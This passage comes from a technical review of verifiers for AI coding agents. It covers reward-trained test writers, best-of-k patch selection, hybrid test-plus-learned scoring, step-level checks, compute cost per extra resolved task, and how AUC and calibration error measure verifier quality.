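| Passes on the original code or fails on the reference patch | 0 |
| Fails before the fix and passes after it, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
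| Same, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Same, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

The system halves a positive reward if the attempt took over eight turns more than the shortest attempt with the same reward.

If patches A, B and C were the labelled patches, Test 2 would accept the only correct patch and reject one of the two wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, which gives a reward of 0.2. A test that also checked for the right mathematical expression would reject B too and receive a reward of 1.0. The toxic Test 4 would receive no reward because it fails on a correct fix.

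Imitation training raised the share of tasks for which the agent wrote a successful test, meaning one that fails before the reference fix and passes after it, from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Doubling the imitation data from 5,000 to 10,000 trajectories didn't help. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage made little progress, probably because the untrained model rarely wrote a test that earned any reward.

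This is better evidence for training than the comparison with Agentless, because the model and setup stay the same. It doesn't show that a trained small model beats a prompted large one, since GPT-5.6-sol reached 87.8% without this training.

### From better tests to better patches

Tao and colleagues use their tests to help the repair agent revise its patch, not to choose among several attempts. The agent writes a patch, and the system runs the test on it. If the patch passes, the process ends. If it fails, the agent reads the output and can revise the patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if the test seems wrong. The agent can't see or change the test's code.

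In one Django task, the first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument was non-empty, so it accepted an empty list. The generated test required an error for an empty list and failed. The agent changed the condition to cover every value except `None`, and the revised patch passed.

The next table shows how the source of the tests affects the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified. The hidden tests in the last row serve only as a reference.

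| Source of tests | Fails before fix, passes after | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Hidden fail-to-pass tests | 100% by definition | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained model lowered the untrained repair agent's score by 3.9 points compared with using no tests, presumably because they led it to change patches that were already correct. Tests from the trained model raised the same agent's score by 2.9 points and the trained agent's by 4.3. Together, the trained models scored 72.6%, which is 11.4 points above the untrained agent without tests. However, 7.1 of those points come from training the repair agent, before it receives any test results.

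By the measure in the second column, the GPT-5.6-sol tests are much more reliable than the trained model's, but they add only about one point more. The gap between them and the hidden tests is larger. A test can fail before the fix and pass after it while covering only part of what the hidden tests check. The hidden tests also have an unfair advantage because their output can reveal requirements that aren't in the issue.

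Results on SWE-bench Pro suggest that limited test coverage is a problem. GPT-5.6-sol's own tests raised its resolve rate by only 0.7 points, while feedback from hidden tests raised it by 11.8. Each submission in *ExecCritic* targets a single behaviour, but SWE-bench Pro tasks have an average of 14 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 3 in SWE-bench Verified.

### Training against deliberately broken patches

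The reward in *ExecCritic* depends on a good supply of wrong patches. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) generate these patches themselves. One model writes a patch and a test for it. The system then creates broken versions of the patch, for example by shifting a boundary or reversing a condition, and a separate model writes others. The system counts only the versions that fail the hidden tests as wrong, and adds wrong patches from other attempts at the same issue.

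The test earns credit for the share of these patches it catches, with a bonus for catching all of them. It loses 0.5 for accepting the model's own patch when that patch is wrong, and 0.25 for rejecting it when it is correct. A crash doesn't count as catching a wrong patch, because otherwise a test that crashed on everything would appear to catch every mistake. Before training, the median test contained no assertions (statements that check a result), so it couldn't have caught anything. After training, the median was 11 assertions.

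On a fixed set of patches, the trained model's tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, up from 70.0%, and accepted 80.0% of the correct ones, up from 68.0%. But only 41.7% of the patches they accepted were correct. These figures are consistent with about one patch in ten being correct. Out of 100 patches, the tests would then accept 8 of the 10 correct ones and about 11 of the 90 wrong ones. When the agent rarely succeeds, even fairly accurate tests can accept more wrong patches than correct ones.

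With eight attempts per task, the share of tasks resolved by the selected patch rose from 33.5% to 50.5% on 270 tasks held out from training. Much of that gain came from better patches, since the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt also rose, from 46.7% to 60.7%. When Mohsin and colleagues kept the original patch writer and replaced only its tests, the resolve rate rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

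The tests were best at catching the kinds of mistakes that the model that wrote them had seen in training. They rejected 91% of patches with those kinds of mistakes, but only 74% of the wrong patches that independent models had produced. The 74% figure is more relevant to selection, where the mistakes come from a real agent.

### When there are no useful tests to run

An execution-based verifier needs a working environment to score patches. To build one for each commit in R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues tried several combinations of package versions until one worked. Their script for pandas starts with Python 3.7 and a matching version of the numerical library NumPy, then moves to 3.8 and 3.10 if the build fails. They describe the process as semi-manual and hard to scale. This mainly hinders training on thousands of repositories, since developers using an agent on their own project can usually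 run its code already.

A working environment doesn't help if the issue leaves out what the test needs to check. Xia and colleagues found that 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite lacked essential information, such as the exact wording of a new error message. A test writer can only guess the wording, and a wrong guess produces a test that rejects correct patches.

Other behaviour needs a lot of set-up to test. A Django test may need settings, a database and sample data, so Jain and colleagues give their testing agent a Django example with this set-up code. Visual output and faults that appear only under heavy load are even harder to check in a short script.

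Test-writing skill also carries over unevenly to other programming languages. After training only on Python, the test agent in *ExecCritic* wrote a test that failed before the fix and passed after it for 66.7% of Rust tasks and 58.3% of C++ tasks, but only 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

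## Choosing one patch from many attempts

In best-of-k selection, a system makes k attempts at a task and submits the one that scores highest. This works only if the attempts differ, so researchers usually raise the temperature, a setting that makes a language model choose less likely words more often. Jain and colleagues made one attempt per task at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, and 25 more at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.9.

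Extra attempts help on only some tasks. The agent that Jain and colleagues trained resolves 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and at least one of 26 attempts passed on 64.4% of the tasks. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of the 26 would pass on practically all of them. The actual figure is lower because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others never. No verifier could improve the result on the 178 tasks where all 26 attempts failed, or on tasks where every attempt passed.

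### The share of the possible gain

A resolve rate of 51% says little about a verifier unless the reader also knows how good the policy is and how many attempts it made. A more useful measure is the share of the possible gain that the verifier recovers:

share = (Best@k − Pass@1) / (Pass@k − Pass@1)

The share is about 0 for random picking, 1 for a verifier that picks a passing patch whenever one exists, and negative for a verifier that does worse than random.

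Pan and colleagues used a verifier to choose among 16 attempts, which raised the resolve rate from 20.6% to 32.0%. A perfect choice would have reached 42.8%, so the verifier gained 11.4 of the 22.2 possible percentage points, or 51%. With 26 attempts, the best system by Jain and colleagues raised the rate from 34.4% to 51.0%. A perfect choice would have reached 64.4%, so this system gained 16.6 of the 30.0 possible points, or 55%.

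Tasks where all the attempts pass or all of them fail add nothing to either gain, so the share can be calculated from results published only for the remaining tasks. For example, the OpenHands team's rubric-supervised critic picked a passing patch from eight attempts on 73.8% of these remaining tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. It therefore gained 15.9 points out of a possible 42.1, a share of 38%.

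The formula assumes that Pass@1 equals the success rate of a random pick from the pool, which isn't always true. Pan and colleagues measured their Pass@1 of 20.6% at temperature 0 but made the other 15 attempts at 0.5. If those attempts succeed less often, a random pick would score below 20.6%, and their verifier would recover somewhat more than 51%.

The share also depends on how the policy fails. Using a learned score alone, without running any tests, Pan and colleagues got a share of 51%, while Jain and colleagues reached 42.8%, a share of only 28%. The verifier used by Jain and colleagues is smaller, with 14 billion parameters against 32 billion, but the policies probably matter too. The agent that Pan and colleagues trained often got stuck in loops, and it submitted no code change in 13.8% of its attempts. A verifier can gain a lot by rejecting attempts like these. A stronger agent more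 often fails with a complete and plausible patch, which is harder to recognise as wrong.

### Combining test results with a learned score

Jain and colleagues resolved about 43% of tasks when they chose patches using either generated tests or the learned score alone, and both methods soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. Combining the two resolved 51.0%.

Combining tests with a learned score helps because the two methods make different mistakes. The agent's confident remarks about its own work can distort the learned score but don't affect test results. When patches tie on the tests, the learned score can separate them. The remarks do carry some information, since removing the agent's thoughts from the verifier's input lowered the resolve rate from 42.8% to 41.4%.

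Let e_k be the learned score of patch k, between 0 and 1, and let t_k be its test score. The hybrid score is

h_k = e_k + t_k, if e_k is among the n highest learned scores

h_k = −∞, otherwise

The test score is the number of generated tests that the patch passes, or zero if another remaining patch does better on the regression tests. Passing one more generated test therefore outweighs almost any difference in the learned score, which mainly removes the least promising patches at the start and breaks ties at the end.

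Suppose an agent makes five attempts at the `kernS` issue from SymPy, and the system keeps the four patches with the highest learned scores. There are 40 regression tests and 10 generated tests.

| Patch | Learned score | Regression tests passed | Generated tests passed | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.81 | 40 | 7 | 7.81 |
| B (wrong) | 0.64 | 40 | 7 | 7.64 |
| C (wrong) | 0.92 | 40 | 5 | 5.92 |
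| D (wrong) | 0.15 | 40 | 8 | Removed |
| E (wrong) | 0.77 | 38 | 8 | 0.77 |

The system removes D, which has the lowest learned score. E breaks two existing features, so its test score drops to zero. A and B tie at seven tests, and the system picks A, the correct patch, because it has the higher learned score.

Simpler rules would have chosen a wrong patch in this example. Using the learned score alone would select C, perhaps because the agent described its work so confidently. Using tests alone would select D, which passes a toxic test that the correct patch fails. Without the regression tests, E would have the highest score, 8.77. In practice, though, the filter can remove a correct patch with a very low learned score before its test results are counted.

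The order of the steps also matters. Suppose D were the only patch to pass all 40 regression tests. If the system compared regression results before removing D, every other patch would get a test score of zero, and the generated tests would not affect the choice. Jain and colleagues avoid this by removing patches first.

### Where the gain from combining them comes from

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of each part by leaving it out or replacing it, always with 26 attempts per task.

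| Selection rule | Best@26 |
|---|---|
| Learned score only | 42.8% |
| Generated and regression tests only | 43.7% |
| Learned score and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Hybrid with tests from a prompted model | 48.8% |
| Hybrid without the top-n filter | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |

Without the filter, the learned score can do almost nothing except break ties, but adding it to the tests raises the resolve rate from 43.7% to 49.8%. Tie-breaking therefore accounts for 6.1 of the 7.3 points that the learned score adds, and the filter accounts for the other 1.2 points, or six tasks. Jain and colleagues think the filter helps by keeping toxic tests from promoting bad patches, as with patch D, but a difference of six tasks could also be due to chance.

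Combining the learned score with regression tests, which the project's developers have already written, raises the resolve rate by 4.6 points. The trained testing agent adds another 3.6 points. A team that can run its project's test suite could therefore get more than half of this gain without training a model to write tests.

Any remaining budget can go to more patches or more tests. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the hybrid's resolve rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. The two options differ by only four or five tasks, but Jain and colleagues note that a run of the testing agent usually costs much less than an attempt at the task.

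### Older verifiers on stronger agents

Shum and colleagues tested whether verifiers built for earlier agents still help with better ones. They made 32 attempts per task with two Qwen coding models, Flash and the stronger Max, and had five verifiers choose among the attempts. Two of the five belong to the hybrid system that came with DeepSWE, Together AI's coding agent. One half of that system runs generated tests, the other gives a learned score, and both extend methods from R2E-Gym.

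| Method | Type | Best@32, Flash | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym | Learned score | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE | Learned score | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Learned score | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Selecting patches with SWE-RM, the paper's own verifier, resolves 52 more tasks than a single attempt by Flash and 38 more than a single attempt by Max. The older verifiers add at most 15 tasks for Flash. For Max, three of the four do worse than a single attempt, even though they choose from 32 attempts.

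They fall short of a random pick by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but a policy's resolve rate can easily vary by about a point between runs, so this doesn't prove they are worse than random. It is safer to conclude that they gave no useful help with Max.

The SWE-Gym verifier's 32,000-token context window may explain nearly all of its failure on Max, since Shum and colleagues got just 67.4% when they limited one of their own verifiers to the same length.

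Window size explains less about the 66.2% scored by DeepSWE's learned verifier. That verifier can read 76,800 tokens, enough for most of the trajectories, and a verifier by Shum and colleagues reached 70.6% with a smaller window of 64,000 tokens, so DeepSWE's score must have other causes as well. Training data may be one, since DeepSWE's verifier was trained on tasks from 10 repositories and SWE-RM on tasks from about 170.

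SWE-RM also had an advantage with Flash and Max because its training data included attempts by both. Shum and colleagues ran the same test with OpenHands-LM-32B, which supplied none of that data. SWE-RM was still the best verifier, at 48.8%, but it led the best older one by only 4.2 points, compared with 7.4 for Flash and 7.0 for Max. Other differences between the policies may explain some of this drop, but it suggests that a good part of SWE-RM's lead on Flash and Max came from training on their attempts.

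The choice of baselines also favours SWE-RM, because Shum and colleagues tested the two halves of DeepSWE's hybrid separately but not together. In R2E-Gym, the hybrid beat the better of its two halves by 7.3 points. If DeepSWE's halves complemented each other equally well on Flash's attempts, the hybrid would reach about 62%, the same as SWE-RM. This is only a guess, since the hybrid's advantage may shrink with stronger policies, but comparing the full hybrid with SWE-RM matters most to someone choosing between the two systems.

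Even with these reservations, SWE-RM is good evidence that a learned score can still improve a fairly strong agent. Without running tests, it added 7.6 points to the score of Max, which already resolves two thirds of the tasks. Perfect selection would reach pass@32, which can't exceed 100%, so SWE-RM achieved at least 7.6 / 33.0, or 23%, of the possible gain, and probably a good deal more.

### Choosing with a general model

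General models that can judge attempts without extra training are also an alternative to trained verifiers. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this alternative in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. They show a model two trajectories for the same task and ask it to rate each on a 20-point scale. They then score each trajectory by averaging all 20 possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single rating the model would write.

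Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, can separate attempts that would otherwise tie. Suppose that on a five-point scale, the model gives one attempt a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, and another a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4. If the model output only its most likely rating, both attempts would get a 5. Their averages are 4.70 and 4.55, so the first attempt is ranked higher. Using the probabilities of YES and NO instead of the written answer applies the same idea.

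Kwok and colleagues tried this 100 times on one pair of attempts at speeding up a database query. With written ratings from 1 to 5, the judge rated the correct attempt higher 12 times and rated both the same 88 times. The average rating was higher for the correct attempt 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-point scale. Breaking the 88 ties with a coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the improvement comes partly from avoiding ties and partly from added information about which attempt is correct.

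They also ask the judge about three criteria separately: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. They repeat every judgement eight times and average the results. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the judge preferred the successful attempt in 78.3% of pairs when it used all three criteria, and in 75.2% to 76.4% when it used only one.

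Comparing every pair becomes expensive as the pool grows. Twenty attempts make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. The attempts that do best in this round then face all the others. With N attempts and p leaders, the number of comparisons is

N + p(N − p) + p(p − 1)/2

With 20 attempts and three leaders, 74 comparisons are needed. Each comparison still requires 24 judgements, one for each combination of criterion and repetition, so even three attempts need at least 72.

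Kwok and colleagues took one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task from each of three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5). The models resolved 76.1% of the tasks on average. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to choose among the three patches raised this to 78.2%. Choosing a correct patch whenever there was one would have raised it to 84.4%, so the judge achieved 25% of the possible gain.

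A user would care more about the gain over the best of the three models, since anyone can run that model alone. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 76.8% of tasks by itself, so adding two more models and the judge raised the rate by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Kwok and colleagues give no margin of error for this result.

The gain is larger on Terminal-Bench, where choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised its score from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect choice would have scored 92.1%, so selection achieved 38% of the possible gain. But the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain amounts to three of them.

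### Whether selection still pays with stronger agents

*SWE-VERIFIER* tests this kind of judge more directly. It applies an earlier blog version of the method by Kwok and colleagues to three attempts by the same policy, with that policy judging its own attempts, and compares the results with those from checking individual steps while the agent works. Costs in the table are multiples of a single attempt's cost, and the figures after "±" show how much the results vary between runs.

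| Strategy | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Best of three, policy as judge | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Perfect choice among three | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |
| Every step, policy as judge | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
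| Selected steps, untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

Choosing among three attempts by MiniMax-M2.7 gained 0.38 points, or about two tasks. This is 6% of the possible gain and well within the variation between runs. The same method gained 1.70 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is 21% of the possible gain and which chance would not easily explain.

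These gains are much smaller than the 16.6 points in R2E-Gym, but strong agents still have room to improve. A perfect choice among three attempts would add 6.7 points for MiniMax-M2.7 and 8.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the much weaker agent in SWE-Gym, the published results for one and eight attempts imply a possible gain of roughly 9 points with three attempts. The earlier work gained more partly because it made many more attempts, and partly because it achieved a larger share of the possible gain.

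The shares may be lower because the remaining failures are subtler. Flawed tests also matter more as agents improve, since easy tasks with sound tests no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. When a task's tests are too strict, the passing attempt may be the one that happened to use the expected function name, and no judge could identify it from the issue.

But *SWE-VERIFIER* doesn't test a trained verifier such as SWE-RM on complete attempts. Its judge is an untrained model rating its own work. The low shares show that this judge is weak on these policies, but not how well a trained verifier would do with the same three attempts.

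### Checking a few steps during the attempt

*SWE-VERIFIER* trains a model with 4 billion parameters to score each action during a single attempt, before the agent carries it out. If the score is above a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent proposes more actions, usually for a total of three, and the small model picks one. With MiniMax-M2.7, the agent proposes more actions on 3.4% of steps, or once or twice per attempt, and this method gave the best result apart from perfect selection. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it practically matched the best of three attempts at about a quarter of the cost.

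Its training data starts from 500 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, weaker and stronger models propose different next actions, and the system runs them to see the results. GPT-5.6 then writes criteria for a good action at that point and scores the proposals. The small model learns from 30,000 of these scores. When it works with an agent, it doesn't see the results of the actions, so it learns to predict them.

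The resolve rate rose by 1.73 points for MiniMax-M2.7 and by 1.67 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the error figures are standard deviations over three runs, the MiniMax gain is a little under two standard errors and the DeepSeek gain about two and a half. The DeepSeek result is also cleaner because it used one fixed threshold with no tuning on the benchmark, while the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 was tuned on 202 of the benchmark's own tasks.

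Training accounts for only part of these gains over a single attempt. Before training, the same small model reached 76.93% with MiniMax-M2.7, 0.27 points below the trained version. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the trained version was ahead by 0.67 points. Training mainly made the model request alternatives less often; the untrained model did so on 12.6% of the steps. The table shows the best of three trained versions. With MiniMax-M2.7, the other two did no better than the untrained model.

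Checking more steps doesn't help. With no checks, the policy resolves 68.5% of the 202 tuning tasks. One trained version raised this to 72.3% when it intervened on about one step in 200, but lowered it slightly, to 67.2%, when it intervened on every step. One possible reason is that the training data contrasts very different actions, while a single policy tends to propose similar ones. The small model may be good at detecting a doubtful action but poor at choosing among close alternatives.

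The timing of the checks also matters. In single runs with MiniMax-M2.7 as its own judge, checking only the last steps of an attempt (4% of steps) gave 76.6%, while checking every fifth step (21% of steps) gave 75.0%. This may be because the agent has little chance to notice and repair a mistake made near the end.

The resolve rate fell to about 70% when the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and had to offer varied ones. The agent moved from exploring to editing at different times than usual, so having to offer varied proposals seems to have disrupted its work.

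### The cost of one more resolved task

The cost of choosing among complete attempts is roughly

cost = k × cost of one attempt + cost of judging

*SWE-VERIFIER* reports that making three attempts and choosing among them cost 3.50 times as much as a single attempt with MiniMax-M2.7 and 4.19 times as much with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attempts account for 3.00 of each total, which implies that judging cost half as much as one attempt with MiniMax-M2.7 and more than one attempt with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A trained verifier that reads each trajectory once and outputs a single word should cost much less.

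Dividing the extra compute by the number of extra tasks resolved makes the methods easier to compare. Jain and colleagues made 25 extra attempts at each of 500 tasks and resolved 83 more tasks, or about 150 extra attempts per additional task resolved. The next table gives the same calculation for the other systems. It leaves out the compute used to run the verifier for SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-RM. For step checks, it leaves out the small model's compute, as *SWE-VERIFIER* does.

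| Method | Extra tasks resolved | Extra cost per extra task, in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, best of 16 | 57 | 130 |
| R2E-Gym hybrid, best of 26 | 83 | 150 |
| SWE-RM with Flash, best of 32 | 52 | 300 |
| SWE-RM with Max, best of 32 | 38 | 410 |
| Policy as judge, MiniMax-M2.7, best of 3 | 2 | 660 |
| Policy as judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, best of 3 | 8.5 | 190 |
| Selected steps, MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.7 | 5 |
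| Selected steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.4 | 8 |

The 660 figure is very uncertain because it is based on a gain of two tasks. The attempts also differ in price, since some of these policies are much larger than others. At the 50 cents per attempt that Together AI paid to generate CoderForge-Preview, 150 attempts would cost $75. That could be worth paying to fix a bug that would otherwise take a developer an afternoon, but not for a routine fix.

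Returns from extra attempts fall quickly, which an average over the whole pool doesn't show. In SWE-Gym, going from one attempt per task to eight took about 76 additional attempts for each extra task resolved, and going from eight to 16 took about 360. Pan and colleagues found that the resolve rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling resolves about the same number of extra tasks but requires twice as many additional attempts as the previous doubling.

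A system doesn't have to make all k attempts before it chooses. The OpenHands team got slightly better results by taking the first attempt that its critic scored above a threshold than by taking the highest-scoring attempt out of eight. Stopping early also takes much less compute, but a fixed threshold works only if a given score means about the same thing on every task.

Step checks use by far the least compute of any method in the table, but they can't match the gains from a large pool of attempts. They added about 1.7 points in *SWE-VERIFIER*, while SWE-RM added 7.6 to a policy that was only somewhat weaker. The compute advantage depends on checking very few steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* estimates that if the policy judged its own proposals at every step, attempts would have to become 66% shorter to offset the compute used by the checks, but the largest reduction it measured was 19%.

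A system can also use both methods, since an agent with step checks still produces complete attempts to choose from. Zainullina and colleagues found that guiding the agent with a critic and selecting among its finished attempts worked better together than separately. Nobody has yet tested that combination with a verifier like SWE-RM on an agent that resolves three quarters of the tasks.

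## Checking a verifier before relying on its scores

Best@k evaluates only the highest-scoring attempt, which is enough for choosing one patch from a fixed set. But stopping early once a score passes a threshold depends on the score's actual value, and reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, including the bad ones. Researchers therefore also report AUC and expected calibration error (ECE).

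### What Best@k, AUC and ECE measure

Best@k depends only on which attempt the verifier ranks first. If a passing patch ranks first among 32 attempts, neither the order of the other 31 nor the size of any score affects the result.

AUC depends on the verifier's whole ranking, since it compares every passing attempt with every failing one. A tie gets half credit, as defined in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026).

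ECE depends on the size of the scores. Shum and colleagues use ten score ranges and give more weight to ranges with more attempts:

ECE = sum over ranges of (attempts in range / all attempts) × |average score − success rate|

Suppose 20 attempts fall into three of the ranges.

| Average score | Attempts | Passing | Success rate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
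| 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.00 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The AUC calculation assumes that all attempts in a range have the same score. Ten attempts pass and ten fail, which makes 100 pairs of one passing and one failing attempt. The passing attempt scores higher in 57 pairs, ties in 31 and scores lower in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (57 + 15.5) / 100 = 0.725.

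Replacing every 0.60 with 0.40 and every 0.90 with 0.70 would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the AUC or Best@k, because the attempts would stay in the same order. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) makes the general point that calibration and the ability to tell cases apart are independent. A verifier that gave 0.51 to every passing attempt and 0.49 to every failing one would select perfectly, despite an ECE of 0.49. If it instead gave every attempt the policy's average success rate, its ECE would be zero, but its scores could not be used to select between attempts.

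A low ECE over all attempts doesn't guarantee that the scores of the submitted patches are reliable. Suppose an agent makes 32 attempts at an easy task, and all of them pass and score 0.95. On a hard task, all 32 attempts fail, but one of them scores 0.95. Of the 33 attempts with that score, 32 pass, so the score looks slightly too low. But the system submits only the highest-scoring attempt for each task, so it submits two patches that scored 0.95, and one of them fails. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* therefore also reports ECE for the selected answers alone, which is more relevant if a user sees the score next to the chosen patch.

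### Two verifiers with the same selection gain

Shum and colleagues argue for AUC and ECE because, in an experiment, two early verifiers improved selection by about the same amount but had very different effects as rewards in reinforcement learning.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gain | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |
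| Training trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Attempts by | Several policies | Off-policy model only |
| Task sources | Several | SWE-rebench |

They also plotted the scores of 32 attempts at each of eight tasks. Verifier A consistently gave high scores to passing attempts and low scores to failing ones. Verifier B gave low scores to many passing attempts and inflated scores to failing ones, so the two groups' scores overlapped.

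One pair like this is enough to show that a verifier that improves patch selection can still provide a poor reward. It is much weaker evidence that poor calibration caused the collapse, because the verifiers also differ in class ratio, policy mix and task sources.

When Shum and colleagues changed only the class ratio from 2:1 to 1:4, ECE on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max rose by 0.178, while AUC fell by only 0.013. The class ratio alone could therefore explain verifier B's higher ECE, but not much of the 0.095 gap in AUC. Using only off-policy data instead of a mixture lowered AUC by another 0.023, and using only SWE-rebench didn't lower it. More than half of the AUC gap remains unexplained and may come from a combination of these choices or from chance in training.

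The training method also makes calibration a doubtful explanation. For each task, Shum and colleagues make 16 attempts, subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier's score is the whole reward, halving every score leaves these normalized rewards unchanged, although it could change the ECE greatly. The size of the scores does matter if the reward also includes a test result. But verifier B's overlapping scores would do harm in either case, because a failing attempt often scores higher than a passing one at the same task.

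Shum and colleagues also argue mathematically, for a simpler training method that multiplies each update by the raw score, that a calibrated verifier adds no systematic bias. That can't be true of every calibrated verifier. One that scores every attempt at the average success rate is calibrated, but its expected update is zero, whereas the true labels would improve the policy.

The calibration figures come from attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, but the reinforcement learning trained a smaller 30-billion-parameter model. A cleaner experiment would rescale verifier B's scores to lower its ECE without changing their order, then repeat the training. If training still collapsed, poor calibration would not be the main cause.

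### How a verifier can have a high AUC and still be unable to select

Shum and colleagues calculate AUC over all 16,000 attempts at once, 32 for each of 500 tasks. Most of the pairs that AUC compares are therefore attempts at different tasks, and a verifier can rank many of these pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of two tasks. It solves the easy task nine times and the hard task once. A verifier scores every attempt at the easy task 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1.

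| Passing attempt | Failing attempt | Pairs | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | Passing attempt |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | Failing attempt |

Suppose a verifier scores all ten attempts at one task 0.9 and all ten attempts at another 0.1, and nine attempts pass on the first task and one on the second. Of the 100 pairs of a passing and a failing attempt, 81 are ranked correctly and 18 tie, so the AUC is (81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90. The ECE is zero because each score equals the pass rate of the attempts that receive it. Yet the verifier can't choose between attempts at the same task, because it gives them all the same score. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models answering questions, using the same counts with scores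 of 1 and 0.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relationship as

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within tasks + (1 − λ) × AUC between tasks

where λ is the share of passing–failing pairs that come from the same task. In the example, λ is 18%. With 500 tasks and an equal number of attempts at each, λ can't exceed 1/500, so at least 99.8% of the pairs behind the AUC in *SWE-RM* compare attempts at different tasks.

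Pooled AUC includes comparisons between patches from different tasks, so a high value can mean that a verifier judges patches well or only that it can tell easier tasks from harder ones. Bulut examined one case where the second explanation was right. Earlier work had reported that a model's internal state after its first few tokens predicts whether it will solve a maths problem. Bulut's close reconstruction had a pooled AUC of 0.849, but its AUC within problems was 0.496, which is no better than chance.

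A similar but smaller gap appears for code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write ten solutions to each of several hundred programming problems, then predicted which solutions were correct without running them. On a programming language not used in training, the predictors' AUC was 0.67 to 0.81 when pooled across problems, but only 0.58 to 0.64 within problems. These were short standalone programs, so the figures may differ for repository tasks.

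The pooled AUCs in *SWE-RM* also provide little information about how well a verifier selects patches. The next table covers attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which resolves 51.6% of the tasks with one attempt.

| Verifier | AUC | ECE | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The SWE-Gym verifier and SWE-RM differ by 0.007 in AUC, but by 54 in the number of tasks resolved when each is used to select patches. One possible explanation is that the SWE-Gym verifier's scores mostly reflect how easy a task is. Another is its short context window, and Shum and colleagues don't explain how they treat attempts too long to score when calculating AUC. Context length matters less for the DeepSWE verifier, which has a longer window. Its AUC is only 0.025 below SWE-RM's, yet selecting patches with it resolves 44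 fewer tasks.

Mistakes at the top of the ranking could also produce such a gap. Suppose 16 of 32 attempts at a task pass, and a verifier ranks them perfectly except that one failing attempt comes first. Its AUC on that task is still 0.94, but the system submits a wrong patch.

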